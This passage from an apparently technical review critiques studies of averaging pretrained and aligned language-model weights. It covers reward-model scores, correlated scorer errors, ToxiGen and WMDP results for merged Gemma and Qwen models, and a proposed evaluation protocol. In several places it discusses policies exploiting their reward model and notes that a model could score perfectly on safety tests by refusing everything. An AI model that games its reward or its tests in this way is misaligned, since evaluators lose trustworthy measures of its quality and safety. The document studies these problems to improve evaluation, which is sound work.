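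Gao and colleagues offer some support for comparing different methods by reward-model score. They found that the relationship between proxy and gold reward was much more similar across PPO and best-of-n sampling than the relationship between KL divergence and gold reward. The match wasn't exact, since PPO started with a larger gap between proxy and gold reward but reached a higher peak gold reward.

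The argument is weaker for DPO, which is why Lin and colleagues call their comparison of RSF and DPO unfair. RSF consistently had the better trade-off, but it had ten rounds in which to learn which outputs this reward model scores highly, while DPO had none. Some of RSF's lead could therefore come from exploiting the reward model.

Lin and colleagues also used a second scorer, PairRM, and found trends similar to those from their own reward model when they averaged different parts of the network. This is useful evidence that the pattern isn't peculiar to one scorer. But they used PairRM on Zephyr-7B-β and their own reward model on OpenLLaMA-3B. Because they never used both scorers on the same path, the similar trends don't rule out exploitation of the reward model on the OpenLLaMA-3B path.

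Even if they had, two reward models can share a mistake. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, work out what this does to a pool of scorers that each choose between two answers. In their simplified setting, m equally reliable scorers whose errors have correlation η are worth

$$\frac{m}{1+\eta(m-1)}$$

independent ones. Suppose each scorer is right 84% of the time. Here is the accuracy of the pool:

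| Correlation of errors | One scorer | Two scorers | Ten scorers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84% | 92% | 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 84% | 88% | 91% |
| 0.8 | 84% | 85% | 87% |

At a correlation of 0.8, a second scorer adds almost no new evidence. If PairRM and the training reward model both favor long answers, they will agree in overrating a padded answer. How strong their agreement is as evidence depends on how their errors are related, and checking the overlap in their training data would be a start.

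The direct test is to score one path with both the training reward model and an independent one, and ideally with human raters as well. Lin and colleagues made neither comparison for the OpenLLaMA-3B or Zephyr path. The test would need only the two checkpoints, a set of prompts and the raters' time, with no new training.

### Toxicity and hazardous knowledge

Hu and colleagues' safety tests show that two parts of alignment can respond differently to averaging. They tested merges of the pretrained and finished versions of each of two models, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. The tests were ToxiGen, where a higher score is safer, and WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge, where a lower score is safer. As in their other experiments, w = 0 is the pretrained model and w = 1 is the finished one. The first column of scores shows instruction following, for comparison.

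| w | Gemma IFEval | Gemma ToxiGen | Gemma WMDP | Qwen ToxiGen | Qwen WMDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.4 | 43.2 | 56.2 | 60.3 | 60.8 |
| 0.5 | 47.5 | 43.3 | 58.8 | 58.5 | 62.1 |
| 0.8 | 67.1 | 58.1 | 58.8 | 58.0 | 62.2 |
| 0.9 | 76.2 | 58.2 | 58.3 | 58.1 | 62.1 |
| 1 | 77.1 | 86.4 | 56.4 | 82.8 | 58.4 |

At w = 0.9, Gemma had lost under 2% of its gain in instruction following but 65% of its gain on ToxiGen. Qwen had lost all of its gain on ToxiGen. Someone who chose w = 0.9 because the model still followed instructions well would have missed the largest change, the loss on ToxiGen.

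The size of the ToxiGen drop is uncertain because both models' scores jump by about 25 points or more in the last tenth of the path. A difference in prompt format between the finished models and the merges could explain this jump, as it could Llama's other sudden changes. But Gemma's instruction-following score doesn't jump there, so for that explanation to hold, the format would have to differ only in the safety tests.

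It is also unclear what the score measures. Hu and colleagues describe ToxiGen as a test of toxic generation, but according to its title, the dataset is for detecting hate speech. If the models had to label statements as hateful or not, the score measured how well they classify hateful text more than how likely they are to write it. Gemma's score is 43.2 at w = 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, which is consistent with the model giving every statement the same label.

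The WMDP scores barely moved, staying between 56.2 and 58.8 for Gemma and between 58.4 and 62.5 for Qwen. This is reassuring evidence that merging has little effect on hazardous knowledge, but WMDP doesn't measure whether a model will share that knowledge. A merge could weaken a model's refusal to explain how to make a dangerous substance without changing its WMDP score.

Hu and colleagues' scores don't quite support their conclusion that no merged model is less safe than the public base model. Every merged Qwen model they tested scored below the base on ToxiGen, by 1.0 to 2.5 points, and every merged Gemma model scored above the base on WMDP, by 1.0 to 2.6 points. These differences are small and may be noise.

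A bigger problem is the choice of baseline. Hu and colleagues argue that merging adds no new risk because anyone can already download the base model. That is reasonable for deliberate misuse, but a company that replaces its finished chatbot with a merged one changes what its ordinary users see, and those users were never talking to the base model. Hu and colleagues do recommend thorough safety testing before anyone deploys a merged model.

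They didn't measure average reward on these merges, but it could easily have missed a change of this kind. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 test prompts invite a hateful reply. θ1 refuses all of them, while an averaged model complies with 10 and loses 4 points of reward each time. The mean reward falls by 10 × 4/1,000 = 0.04. If individual rewards have a standard deviation of 1.5, the standard error of the mean is 0.047, which is larger than the drop. An improvement of 0.05 on each of the other 980 prompts would more than cancel it. Yet the rate of harmful replies to those 20 prompts has risen from 0% to 50%. If the reward model tends to score more compliant answers higher, the mean could even rise because the averaged model stopped refusing.

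### A sounder way to test averaging

A better test would use reward models to narrow down the choices and people to make the final comparison. The training reward model can still screen the full range of w. A second reward model, fitted to different comparisons, preferably from different raters, would then score the same responses. The two scales needn't match, because the test compares the share of the gain from θ0 to θ1 that each averaged model keeps. In the invented example with an exploit, the averaged model keeps 70% of the proxy gain. If an independent scorer measured real quality, the model would keep 100% of the gain on that scorer if the exploit had faded and 40% if it had persisted.

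People should then compare a few finalists, including the chosen average, θ1 and the strongest rival, on new prompts. The raters shouldn't know which model wrote which answer, and the responses shouldn't be cut off at an artificial limit.

Length needs separate treatment. One option is to fit the raters' choices with

$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \sigma\big(a + b\,(\text{length}_A - \text{length}_B)\big),$$

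where σ is again the logistic function, b is the effect of length and a is the preference that remains when the answers are equally long. Suppose a = 0.1, b = 0.2 per 100 tokens, and model A's answers are always 150 tokens longer. Its raw win rate is 60%, but its length-controlled win rate is 52.5%. Both figures are worth reporting, because a longer answer is sometimes better for containing more useful information, and the adjustment removes that advantage along with the padding.

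To claim that averaging doesn't hurt alignment, the team should decide in advance how large a loss it would tolerate, then show that the loss is smaller than that. A nonsignificant difference isn't enough, because a very small test could easily produce one. If the team would tolerate a loss of 3 percentage points, the whole 95% confidence interval for the averaged model's win rate against θ1 must lie above 47%. A win rate of exactly 50% would narrowly fail this test with 1,000 comparisons (46.9% to 53.1%) but pass with 2,000 (47.8% to 52.2%).

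Those intervals assume one comparison per prompt and no ties. If several people rate the same prompt, their judgements aren't independent, so the interval should come from resampling whole prompts. Even then, the interval covers only uncertainty about one pair of checkpoints. Repeating preference training with several random seeds, and averaging each resulting θ1 with θ0, would show how much the result depends on the seed.

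Safety results should be reported separately from average preference. The tests should cover honesty, hateful output and refusals of dangerous requests. They should also include harmless requests that sound dangerous, since a model could otherwise get a perfect score by refusing everything. Every model, including θ0 and θ1, should be tested with the same prompt format. Detecting rare failures takes large samples. If a model gives no harmful answers to 300 dangerous requests, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 1%, and lowering that bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 requests with no harmful answers.
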